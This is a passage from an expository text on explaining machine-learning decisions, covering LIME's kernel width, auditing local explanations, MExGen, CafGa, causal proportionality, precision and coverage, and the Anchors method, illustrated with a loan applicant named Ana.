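For a classifier, shrinking the region doesn't always show what matters nearby. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) compared LIME at its default width, 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, with a narrower setting. On data shaped like two half-moons, the narrower setting followed the model's decision boundary more closely but still missed its local shape. The paper's method centres the region on the nearest part of the boundary instead of on the case, and matched the model better. For Ana, that would mean sampling around debts of 40% of income, where the decision changes, instead of around her own 45%.

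Small regions also make explanations unstable. LIME draws new samples on each run, and if only a few carry much weight, the coefficients depend on which ones it drew. *OptiLIME* (2020) measured this on a toy dataset. As the kernel width grew, the surrogate's fit to the model got worse and its coefficients varied less between runs. *Green LIME* (2025) adds that stability is especially doubtful when each query to the model uses so many resources that only a few samples are practical.

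Widening the region until the coefficients settle down can produce a stable explanation that is wrong. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that linear LIME's apparent robustness over larger neighbourhoods came from the rigidity of the linear model, not from a faithful match to the black box. In the cubic example, a line fitted from −3 to 3 would have a slope of about +2.4 on every run with enough samples, but the sign would still be wrong for an applicant who can only make small changes.

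### Features that vanish

A moderate width can also fail. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out LIME's coefficients exactly for a linear model, which should be the easiest case. Each coefficient is proportional to the feature's true effect, so irrelevant features get a coefficient of zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width.

Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on *f*(*x*) = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, where the two features have equally large effects, and added eight features with no effect. At a width of 1, they got coefficients of about 11.4 for *x*₁, −4.1 for *x*₂, and zero for the rest. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for *x*₂ disappeared, while the one for *x*₁ stayed nonzero.

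This result comes from the bins, because LIME's coefficient for a feature in this setting is the average output for samples in the same bin as the case, minus the average for samples outside it. For a linear model, that difference depends only on how far apart the feature's average values are inside and outside the bin. Changing the width changes the weights, which changes both averages. At a width of 0.53, the two averages happened to be equal for *x*₂.

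*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that this failure depends on how LIME draws its samples. If LIME uses a separate mean and spread for each bin, instead of the same ones for all bins, no choice of width can reduce its coefficient for a feature of a linear model to zero, but the number of bins still can. For one linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five brought nearly all of LIME's coefficients close to zero, both in theory and in repeated runs.

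The cubic example shows how that can happen. If we divide the range from −3 to 3 into five equal bins, the applicant is in the middle of the central one. By symmetry, the scores inside that bin average zero, and so do the scores outside it. LIME would therefore assign *x* an effect of zero, whatever the width.

### Applicants who could not exist

An explanation can also go wrong because the altered copies are unrealistic. LIME would vary Ana's income and her debt share separately. A copy with an income of 30,000 and the same 45% debt share would have yearly debt payments of 13,500, which is 1,800 more than Ana pays. The model accepts that copy, so 30,000 looks like the income she needs. But Ana's debt share falls as her income rises, so 29,250 is enough.

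With more features, the copies can be stranger, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. The bank's model would have had no training examples like this, so its output could be almost anything, but that output would still affect the coefficients. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises anyone using these methods to report how they generated the altered inputs and what they did to keep them realistic. It also recommends describing the region where the explanation is valid and checking how well the surrogate fits there.

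### Choosing a width

Researchers have no accepted rule for choosing the kernel width. In 2020, Garreau and von Luxburg wrote that finding a well-founded rule was still an open problem. *BayLIME* (2020) described the best available strategy as trying different settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion for real data, although smaller widths recovered the known structure more clearly in its own simulation.

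Choosing the explanation that looks most sensible is risky, because it may just be the one the analyst expected. A bank wanting to show that its model rewards *x* could choose the interval from −3 to 3 and report a slope of +2.4 without stating anything false.

The results in *OptiLIME* suggest a more disciplined approach. Fit falls and stability rises with width, so an analyst can decide in advance on the worst fit they would accept and then take the widest region that achieves it. They would have to repeat the search for each case, because a width that suits one applicant may not suit another. However, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that, for linear models, increasing an already large width hardly changed the explanations.

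*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the region a given explanation covers. The method takes an explanation of one case and a minimum fidelity, then searches for the largest box around the case within which the explanation meets that minimum with high probability. For example, the line −3*x* matches the slope of the cubic model at *x* = 0 and differs from the model's score by *x*³. If the bank tolerates an error of 0.1, it can state that the line holds for *x* between about −0.46 and 0.46. The applicant then knows the range over which she can rely on the explanation, and the bank can reuse it for other applicants in that range.

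### Does a smaller region lower the error?

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. They turn each case into a list of yes-or-no features and make altered copies by flipping each feature independently with probability

e^(−σ) / (1 + e^(−σ)).

Here a larger σ means a smaller region, the reverse of LIME's kernel width. At σ = 0, each feature flips half the time, so the explanation isn't local at all. At σ = 1, about 27% of the features flip, and at σ = 1.75 about 15% do.

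Their explanations are linear models with at most *k* features that must match the model's output exactly on the original case. The main measure of quality, relevance error, is how much the model's output differs between the original and the copies to which the explanation assigns the same value. In one of the paper's examples, a bank approves a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant has an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income. If the model refuses 2% of applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

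The main comparison of regions used neural networks trained on four datasets, with five features per explanation, 5,000 copies per case and ten cases per dataset. As σ rose from 0 to 1.75, making the region smaller, relevance error fell by a factor of about three on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, and by about 1.7 on two tasks with numerical outputs. The error didn't fall steadily on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants.

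Koriche and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS network has little local structure to capture, because its prediction error of 0.405 was by far the highest in the study. This argument is not strong, because that error measures how badly the network predicts real outcomes, and an explanation only has to match the network. There may instead have been less room for improvement on COMPAS, since at σ = 1 the faster of their two algorithms had an average relevance error of 0.057 there and 0.097 on Adult. The COMPAS errors also varied widely between the ten cases, with a spread of 0.127, so a different ten could easily give a different average.

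Some of the improvement on the other datasets comes from the measure itself. When fewer features flip, the copies are more like the original, and the model is more likely to treat them alike even if the explanation is poor. If no features flipped, the error would be zero. Some copies also describe impossible people, because the study splits most numerical attributes into four brackets and flips each bracket separately, so a copy can be in two brackets of the same attribute or in none.

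The same study compared these explanations with LIME's on 16 datasets. LIME often had a lower average error across the neighbourhood, but its linear model failed to match the network's output on the original case in all 160 tests. LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact algorithm's on 15 datasets and equal on the other. On the four datasets where the study varied the sample size, more samples did not help LIME, which did worse with 100,000 copies than the study's methods did with 100. An explanation can therefore have a low average error across the neighbourhood and still not fit the case of the person who asked for it.

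Explaining a smaller region can also require more data. For the faster algorithm, one part of the number of samples needed for a mathematical guarantee grows by a factor of about 1.6 at σ = 1, 5.7 at σ = 2 and 31 at σ = 3. The exact algorithm avoids this increase but can take far longer to run. These are worst-case figures, and in the experiments the error stopped falling after 1,000 to 5,000 copies.

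### What a local explanation reveals about other cases

An explanation of a model's decision about one person may contain no error and still reveal nothing about the model's decisions on anyone else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) define an informative explanation by starting with the class *F* of models the reader considers possible. Once the reader knows the model's output on a case *x*₀, only the models in *F* that give that output remain. An explanation narrows these down to the models that would also have produced the same explanation. It is informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the models left after the explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those left before it.

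Whether an explanation passes this test depends on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope at the case) | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on steepness | Limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
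| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | | That it really is the nearest |

In the proof for gradients, one starts with any model and any finite list of other cases. One can bend the model in a tiny neighbourhood of *x*₀ to give it any slope there without changing its output on any listed case. The slope at *x*₀ therefore rules out no possible outputs for those cases. Explaining more cases doesn't help, because one can bend the model around each of them too.

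An explanation of the slope at one point can cover a region around it if it also limits how fast the slope changes. Suppose the applicant at *x* = 0 learns that the slope of the cubic model is −3 there. The slope alone guarantees nothing about her score at *x* = 0.1. But if the bank adds that the slope never changes by more than 18 per unit of *x*, which is true between −3 and 3, her score after raising *x* must lie within 9*x*² of −3*x*. At *x* = 0.1, it is between −0.39 and −0.21. She can be certain that raising *x* by less than a third will lower her score.

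The last row of the table works in a similar way. "You would have been accepted with an income of 30,000" describes one hypothetical applicant. If the bank can also guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, Ana learns that everyone closer to her than that applicant would also have been rejected. The usual search methods can't guarantee this because they look for a close case without proving that it is the closest.

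The test covers only what a reader can conclude with certainty, so an explanation can fail it and still be a good guide to the models people build. Günther and colleagues accept that failing explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. An explanation can also pass by ruling out very little, so passing doesn't make it useful. The result matters most for someone like Ana, who will act on the explanation and can't run the model to check it.

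### Checking explanations from outside

Ana might not trust the bank's explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether an outside auditor could check such explanations without access to the model. The auditor has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. It is bad if the classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share γ of the cases in the region. The auditor has to estimate how often explanations are bad.

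To do this, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. The key quantity, λ, is the share of the population that falls inside the smallest region the explainer uses. (The paper calls λ "locality", although a lower λ means a more local explanation.) If λ is one in a million and the auditor has 10,000 applications, the person in that smallest region will almost certainly be the only applicant in it. If the bank made up the explanation, nothing in the files would contradict it.

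Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. With too few, for any auditing procedure there is some model and some set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. This is true even when each explanation is as simple as a box within which the model supposedly always makes the same decision. In the other direction, they give a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

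1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the leeway allowed on the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the leeway on the final estimate. If λ is 1% and both γ and ε₁ are 10%, the second term is already a million.

With many features, λ can become extremely small. In the paper's example, the data lie on three closely spaced, nested spheres. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere must use a flat boundary to approximate the model within a ball around that point. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate the classes, while a ball small enough for one to work contains hardly any of the data. In *d* dimensions, the explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. That maximum is one case in nine for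 three features and about one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

The spheres are an artificial example, and a model with many features can still behave simply over large regions. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similar problems with explanations of image classifiers. These explanations often highlight individual pixels and would hardly apply to any other natural photograph. They conclude that an auditor of such systems needs more access to the model. For instance, an auditor who could run the model on any input could make up applicants inside Ana's region instead of waiting for real ones.

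Without that access, an outsider can only check explanations that cover enough people. One example is the bank's cohort explanation, that it refuses everyone with an income below 30,000 and debts above 40% of that income. If 15% of applicants meet both conditions, a file of 1,000 decisions should contain about 150 such people, and a single acceptance among them would prove the explanation wrong.

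## Choosing the level of detail

A file of decisions could prove the bank's cohort explanation wrong only because the explanation gave exact cutoffs. A vaguer version, such as "We refuse people in this group if their finances are weak", could cover the same applicants, but no acceptance would prove it wrong. So after choosing which cases an explanation covers, its author still has to decide how much detail to give.

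### Four ways to change the detail

The writer of an explanation can make it more or less specific by changing the vocabulary. In the advertising experiment by Ramon and colleagues, an explanation could name a website or a category of websites. Ana's bank could write about her car loan, her debts or her finances.

The author can also keep the vocabulary and state the values more or less precisely. Ana's income could be described as 26,000, as between 25,000 and 30,000, or as low. A coarse value gives as much information about the outcome as an exact one if its edges fall where the model's behaviour changes. "Between 20,000 and 35,000" is a narrower range than "below 30,000", but it gives less information about the decision because it includes incomes on both sides of the bank's cutoff.

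If the model's input is text, an explanation can point to a word, a phrase or a sentence. A smaller unit isn't always clearer. In "I don't want to eat raw meat", the word "raw" alone doesn't show what the writer thinks of raw meat.

Finally, the author decides how much of the causal chain to include. "You met two of our three conditions" covers one link. The bank could add that Ana met the debt condition because her payments take 45% of her income, and that they take 45% because she pays 11,700 a year out of an income of 26,000. Each link adds detail without making the earlier ones more exact.

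These choices are separate. "Your financial health score is 412.7" combines an exact value with a very abstract variable, and Ana could do little with it.

### One refusal at three levels

All three of these letters concern Ana's application and nobody else's:

| Level | What the bank writes | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "Your income is too low and your debts are too high." | See which parts of her finances counted against her |
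| Middle | "Your income is below 30,000 and your debts take more than 40% of it." | Compare her own figures with the lines and set targets |
| Detailed | "Your income is 26,000, and our line is 30,000. You pay 2,400 a year on your car and 9,300 on other debts. Together these take 45% of your income, and our line is 40%." | Also find out which figure is wrong |

Suppose Ana has already paid off her car, but the bank's records are out of date. Her debts actually take 36% of her income, so the model should have accepted her. She can't tell this from the abstract letter, because for all she knows 36% is too high. With the middle letter, she can work out that her share is under 40% and that the bank has made a mistake. Because she knows her own finances, she could use this letter to catch any error that made the model wrongly count a condition against her. To find out whether the error is in her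 income or her payments, she needs the detailed letter. An even longer letter, with the date of every car payment, would help only if she and the bank disagreed about the payments themselves.

### From sentences to phrases

A person can write those letters by hand because the bank's rule is short. Finding out which parts of a long article mattered to a language model's summary takes software, which has to divide the article into units, such as words or sentences, and score each one. Scoring every word takes many runs of the model and produces more scores than anyone wants to read. Scoring whole sentences takes fewer runs but may not show which part of a sentence mattered.

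Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe a procedure called MExGen that starts with large units and splits only the important ones:

1. It divides the input into sentences, or into paragraphs if the text is very long.
2. It deletes some of these units, runs the model on what remains, and measures how far the output has moved from the original.
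3. It gives each unit a score for its effect on the output.
4. It splits the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, leaves the rest whole, and scores again.

The simplest version deletes one unit at a time. The score of unit *s* is then

*S*(full input) − *S*(input without *s*),

where *S* is a number for how well the model's output still matches the original. If the model reveals its probabilities, *S* can be the average log-probability of the original output. If it returns only text, *S* can be a similarity score from a second, smaller model.

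In an article with 20 sentences of six phrases each, deleting every phrase in turn takes 120 runs. If MExGen scores the sentences first and then splits the top three into phrases, it needs 20 runs for the sentences and 18 for the phrases, or 38 in all. But if two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so both get low scores and MExGen splits neither.

A version called C-LIME reduces that problem by sometimes deleting two or three units together. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the results. LIME may delete most of the text, but C-LIME limits the number of deletions so that every altered copy stays close to the original. MExGen therefore narrows the region as well as choosing the level of detail.

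To test fidelity, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the top-ranked parts of each input until a fifth of the text was gone, and plotted how much the output changed as they did so. A larger area under the curve means the explanation found parts that mattered more. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, which also scores spans of text, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, MExGen's C-LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarising news articles, where C-LIME scored 32.1 and PartitionSHAP 33.2.

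These scores don't isolate the benefit of going from coarse to fine, because the two methods also calculate importance differently. In one test, C-LIME did better than a standard version of LIME that used the same units and the same number of model runs, so at least some of MExGen's advantage must come from how it scores the units.

The researchers also asked two language models to rank the units directly. On one set of news articles, the small model Granite-3.3-8B scored 9.5 for its own ranking, against 18.9 for C-LIME. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.5 against 12.7 on the same set, and came closer on another, with 13.5 against 14.1. Running the model on altered inputs was the more reliable way to find what mattered, but it may be less necessary for stronger models.

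In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56.2% preferred explanations that mixed phrases with sentences and 43.8% preferred sentences alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the survey does not show that readers want mixed levels of detail.

### Letting the reader group the words

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, object that MExGen can miss an important phrase inside a sentence that scores low overall. They also question whether MExGen's fixed units, such as sentences and phrases, will make sense to the reader. Their tool, CafGa, lets the user decide which words belong together.

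The user writes a task for the model and a true-or-false test of its answer, such as whether the answer contains "no". CafGa deletes groups of words in many combinations and asks the model for ten answers each time. It uses the share of answers that pass the test to estimate the probability of passing, then calculates each group's contribution from these estimates with a version of SHAP. It checks the result by deleting the groups in order of importance, and separately by adding them back to an empty text. It plots the effect against the percentage of words changed, because plotting it against the number of groups would favour users who made large ones.

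In the paper's main example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the customer loves beef but won't eat it raw. The model correctly answers no. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the sentence about tartare and the one about raw meat, but didn't show whether it mattered that the restaurant serves nothing else. The user then put phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" into their own groups. These groups had high scores, and fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

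The scores show that the right phrases affected the answer, which is weaker evidence than Boyle and colleagues need to conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning. A model that combined the facts and one that merely reacted to "tartare" and "only" near "raw meat" could produce similar scores. To tell them apart, the user could change the text so that the restaurant also serves well-done steak, and see whether the answer changes. Smaller groups also make a high fidelity score easier to get, since the test can remove the words that matter without first removing the filler around them.

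In the evaluation, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used CafGa to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task. Four other people who work with AI then picked the most helpful explanation from sets of three, one made by a person with CafGa, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. For questions that require combining several facts, they chose the human-made explanation 75% of the time, its best result. On a seven-point scale for ease of use, the novices rated CafGa 3.0 and the experienced users rated it 5.0.

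These percentages are rough because they come from only four judges. The judges chose what seemed most helpful to them, and nobody tested whether they could then predict the model's answers. The result still supports grouping words by meaning, at least where someone has time to do it, but a bank sending thousands of letters doesn't have that time.

### The case for abstraction

The earlier example of the pigeon that pecks at red comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. He used it in 1992 to illustrate what he called proportionality, the idea that a cause should contain neither too little nor too much for its effect. In his view, the pigeon, Sophie, pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet.

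One way to make this precise is a test called screening off. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, says that one cause screens off a second if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Had the target been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. Similarly, if Ana's debts stay at 45% of her income, her income being below 30,000 screens off its being exactly 26,000, because the model would still have refused her at, say, 28,000.

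But calling the narrower claim false seems too strong. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 with a case in which a quantity *Y* depends on another quantity *X*, and *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22. The claim "*X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6" is more specific than necessary, since *X* = 22 would also have made *Y* equal 6, but it still seems true. In the earlier cubic model, applicants at *x* = 0 and *x* ≈ 1.73 likewise both score zero, and each applicant's score still depends on her own *x*.

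*Proportionality* (2021), which summarises part of the book *Causation With A Human Face*, accepts this objection and makes proportionality a matter of degree. It distinguishes false claims, which describe a dependence that doesn't exist, from true claims that omit one that does. "Sophie pecked because the target had some colour or other" is false because she would not peck at a blue target. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" is true but leaves out that she would have pecked at other reds. Omission is the more useful idea for someone writing an explanation, because it identifies what is missing, such as the 30,000 line when a letter gives only Ana's income.

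The same reasoning favours high-level explanations of complicated systems. In an example from Hilary Putnam, a square peg won't go into a round hole. One could explain this by the shapes of the peg and the hole, or by the exact physical configuration of the peg and the board. The configuration includes every detail, but it obscures the simple pattern that any square peg of that size would also fail to fit.

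James Woodward, another philosopher in this debate, came to define proportionality without a penalty for superfluous detail. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that a description in fundamental physics then satisfies the definition best. Woodward replies that nobody ever has such a description, so the best available explanation is always a high-level one. That reply doesn't apply to AI models, because a developer can print every number in a neural network and every step of its calculation for a given input. So the reason for leaving most of this detail out of an explanation must be that it makes no difference to the outcome, or that nobody could read it.

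### What makes an explanation deeper

Woodward's manipulationist account treats an explanation as a general rule that gives the right result in the actual case and in at least one changed case where the result is different. When the account is applied to AI, one explanation is deeper than another if it has more abstract variables, broader scope or greater accuracy. Each of these improves an explanation by letting it answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

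Up to a point, making an explanation more abstract also lets it cover more cases. If the bank's explanation says "debts above 40%" instead of "debts of 45%", it applies to more applicants. It remains just as accurate, because the model treats all debts above 40% the same.

Going further does reduce accuracy. Suppose the bank defines "financial strain" as having a low income or high debts, and says it refuses everyone under strain. An applicant can meet or not meet each of the model's three conditions, which makes eight combinations. If all eight were equally common, the strain rule would be right for six of them. It would be wrong about people whose only problem is a low income or high debts. Ana wouldn't notice, because the rule gives the right answer for her. But if she raised her income enough or reduced her debts enough, but not both, she would wrongly expect another refusal.

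An explanation can also be true of many models without helping anyone predict accurately what one of them will do. The newsgroup classifier examined in the LIME paper had learned to associate the word "Posting" with atheism. "The model relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data" is true of that classifier and many others. This explanation can help a developer look for similar accidents elsewhere, but it doesn't help anyone predict how the classifier will label a particular post, whereas "the word 'Posting' counts towards atheism" does. At the other extreme, a table of the model's output for every possible input would be perfectly accurate and cover everything, but it would be useless to a reader because it contains no abstraction.

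The account has no rule for how much accuracy to give up for a more abstract or broader explanation. That depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. Ana could lose a year if hers is slightly less accurate near the two lines, while the developer can tolerate exceptions in a first guess.

### The case for concrete detail

A more general cause doesn't always make a better explanation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives the example of Socrates, who died because he drank hemlock. "He died because he drank some poison" is more general, and other poisons would have killed him too, but it doesn't seem like a better explanation. Similarly, "Lucy's dropping that rock" explains the ruin of a sandcastle at least as well as "the propulsion of some object with suitable momentum".

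Yablo suggested weighing a cause's generality against how natural the category is. This would count against a cause such as "red, or food, or a tickle on the chin", which is just a list, but it would count less against "some poison", which is an ordinary category.

A more practical reason to name the hemlock is that someone who doubts the explanation can examine the cup for it, but would hardly know where to start with "some poison". According to the survey, removing particular individuals from causes also threatens the link between causation and moral responsibility. For example, nobody can blame Lucy if the cause is described only as an object with momentum.

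People who want to contest a decision also need specific details. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant because of a missed phone bill in March. If any missed payment would have had the same effect, "There was a missed payment on your record" is the more proportional explanation. But the applicant needs to know which bill it was, including the name of the phone company, to look for a receipt and prove the record wrong, even though that name made no difference to the model.

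So proportionality is a good guide for explaining what would have changed the decision, but a poor one for checking the facts behind it. An explanation can often do both with little extra detail. For example, "Your income is 26,000, and our line is 30,000" gives Ana the figure to check and the line that mattered.

### Scoring specificity

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tried to measure specificity numerically in a study of image classifiers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout on pictures of flowers, pets, everyday objects and textures. The models chose between two, three or four classes, with one or five labelled examples of each class. GPT-5-thinking-mini scored the explanations.

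For specificity, the judge had to estimate what share of the features in an explanation were precise and non-generic. None earned a score of 1, up to a third a 2, up to two thirds a 3, anything short of all a 4, and all a 5. Conciseness depended on how much of the text the judge could remove without losing meaning. These are the average scores across all four models:

| Format of the explanation | Specificity | Conciseness |
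|---|---|---|
| Free text | 3.73 | 4.81 |
| List of features | 3.81 | 4.97 |
| Features with values, plus if-then rules | 4.14 | 4.95 |
| Axioms in a formal logic | 2.85 | 4.94 |

The format with rules probably scored highest because its prompt also asked for the value of each feature in the picture. The axioms were almost as concise as any other format but far less specific. Qwen's were an extreme case, scoring 5.00 for conciseness and 1.09 for specificity. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues think that models copied the form of the logic without filling in what was in the picture. The prompt used placeholders such as "F1" for the features, and a model that left them in place would get scores like Qwen's. Gemini's axioms scored 3.98 for specificity, so axioms don't have to be vague.

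To check the judge, three researchers scored a sample of 192 explanations using the same rubric, with two of them rating each explanation. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human average was 0.61 for specificity, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.50 for conciseness, partly because nearly every explanation scored close to 5, so there was little variation to rank. A second judge model, which also saw the labelled pictures, gave specificity scores about half a point higher on average. The rubric can therefore be used to compare formats scored by the same judge, but a 4 from one judge may not mean the same as a 4 from another.

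A deeper problem with the rubric is that it counts precise features whether or not they matter. "Five drops of water on the left petal" is precise but doesn't help identify a flower. A separate score in the study, local discriminativeness, rates whether the features distinguish the predicted class from the other options. In the three formats other than axioms, this score correlated more strongly with correct classification (0.30 to 0.35) than specificity did (about 0.13 to 0.18). These correlations don't show that distinguishing details caused the correct answers.

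### Two failures and how to test for them

An explanation can be so vague that it fits any case. You can test for this by applying it to cases with the opposite outcome and checking whether it still seems to fit. "Your finances were too weak" would seem to fit many applicants the bank accepted, such as someone with an income of 27,000 and no debts, but "Your income is below 30,000 and your debts take more than 40% of it" fits none of them. The second explanation also fits many other refused applicants, which is fine because the model refused them for the same reason.

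An explanation can also contain detail that makes no difference to the outcome. You can test a detail by changing it, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. If Ana's letter mentioned that she applied on a Tuesday, changing the day would show that it didn't matter.

Sometimes the bank has to change two details at once to see that they matter. Suppose another applicant has a low income, high debts and a new job, and the model refuses anyone with at least two of these. Changing any one of them leaves the other two, so the model still refuses him. If the bank tested them only one at a time, all three would seem irrelevant, and it would have no reasons to give in his letter.

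A detail that makes no difference to the outcome may still belong in the letter if the reader needs it to check the facts.

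## Balancing detail against reach

Adding detail to an explanation can reduce the number of people it covers. If Ana's bank writes "income below 30,000" instead of "low income", the explanation becomes more exact and still covers the same applicants. But if the bank adds a second condition, "and debts above 40% of income", the explanation covers fewer applicants. Whether the second condition is worth adding depends on how many applicants it leaves out and how many mistakes it avoids.

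### Counting precision and coverage

Write *x* for the person whose decision the bank is explaining, *z* for an applicant picked at random, and *A* for the reason the bank gives. Let *A*(*z*) = 1 if the reason applies to *z*. Then

coverage of *A* = P(*A*(*z*) = 1)

precision of *A* = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *A*(*z*) = 1),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The model refused Ana, so the precision of a reason in her letter is the share of the people it applies to whom the model also refuses.

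Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants:

| Problems | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | Accept |
| Low income only | 100 | Accept |
| High debts only | 120 | Accept |
| New job only | 100 | Accept |
| Low income and high debts | 120 | Refuse |
| Low income and new job | 60 | Refuse |
| High debts and new job | 40 | Refuse |
| All three | 60 | Refuse |

The model refuses 280 people. Ana is one of the 120 with a low income, high debts and no new job. The bank could give her any of these reasons:

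| Reason | Applies to | Of whom refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 340 | 240 | 71% | 34% |
| Low income and high debts | 180 | 180 | 100% | 18% |
| Low income, high debts and not a new job | 120 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| Low income or high debts | 500 | 280 | 56% | 50% |
| At least two of the three problems | 280 | 280 | 100% | 28% |

The explanation "low income" is wrong about the 100 people who have no other problem. Adding "and high debts" excludes those 100 people, but it also excludes 60 whom the model refuses for a low income and a new job. Adding "and not a new job" excludes another 60 people without correcting any errors.

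The earlier "financial strain" rule, "low income or high debts", applies to all 280 people the model refuses but also to 220 people it accepts, so anyone who used it to predict refusals would be wrong about almost half the people it covers.

Precision and coverage are each easy to achieve if the other doesn't matter. The bank could describe Ana so exactly that the description fits nobody else, which would give it 100% precision but 0.1% coverage. A reason that applied to everybody would have 100% coverage but 28% precision.

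The last row of the table has higher coverage than "low income and high debts" and the same precision. It is also exact for everyone, because it implies that the model accepts the other 720 applicants. But it takes more effort to use, because the reader has to check three conditions and count how many hold, while someone who meets both conditions in "low income and high debts" doesn't have to check anything else.

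### When detail and reach conflict

When an explanation is a list of conditions joined by "and", each new condition adds detail and either shrinks the region or leaves it the same. But the bank could also add whole rules. "Low income and high debts" covers 180 of the 280 refusals. Adding a second rule, "low income and a new job", raises the total to 240, and adding a third, "high debts and a new job", covers all 280. Precision stays at 100% throughout. So the bank has to choose between exact detail and full reach only if it limits the explanation's length.

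There is good reason to limit the number of conditions in an explanation. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. In their loan example, two conditions, on income and debts, left an error of 2%. Guaranteeing the approval would take six, adding conditions on the applicant's account age, citizenship, credit history and employment.

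More detail can even widen the region where an explanation holds. In the earlier example where the score was *x*³ − 3*x*, suppose the bank tolerates an error of up to 0.1 for the applicant at *x* = 0. If it tells her only "your score is about 0", the explanation holds for *x* within about 0.033 of hers. If it adds the slope, −3, the explanation holds within the 0.46 calculated earlier, a region 14 times as wide, and if it gives her the full formula, the explanation holds for everybody.

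This works because the model's decisions follow a regular pattern. If a model used 20 yes-or-no conditions and coin tosses had set its decision for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, knowing one decision would reveal nothing about the decisions for similar combinations. An explanation could then cover more combinations precisely only by listing them.

### How Anchors searches for a rule

For most models, nobody can manually fill in a table like the one from Ana's bank. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method that finds rules by experiment. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, under which the model's output almost always stays the same even if the rest of the input changes. For example, the paper's sentiment classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the words "not" and "bad" together anchor that prediction.

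Anchors were designed partly to fix a problem with LIME. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in its explanation of one review and a negative weight in another. Each explanation was accurate for its own review, but a reader couldn't tell which other reviews it applied to. An anchor makes a prediction only when all its conditions hold, so a reader can tell which reviews it covers.

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among the rules that pass, the method prefers the one with the widest coverage. It can't try every combination of conditions, because their number grows exponentially, so it builds a rule step by step:

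1. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It makes candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the case.
3. For each candidate, it generates inputs that meet the conditions, runs the model on them, and records how often the output matches the original one.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
5. It stops if it is confident that this precision is above the threshold. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

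For Ana, the empty rule has a precision of 28%. The candidates are "low income" at 71%, "high debts" at 65% and "not a new job" at 16%, so the method keeps "low income". Adding "not a new job" would lower the precision to 55%, while adding "high debts" raises it to 100%, so the method adds "high debts" and stops, with a coverage of 18%.

In practice, the method has to estimate these percentages from samples, and each sample requires another run of the model. To save runs, it keeps a range of plausible values for each candidate's precision and takes the next samples for the current leader and the rival whose range reaches highest. It stops when the bottom of the leader's range is above the top of the rival's, give or take a small tolerance. A few dozen samples would be enough to rule out "not a new job", but telling 71% from 65% with little or no tolerance would take several hundred for each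 candidate.

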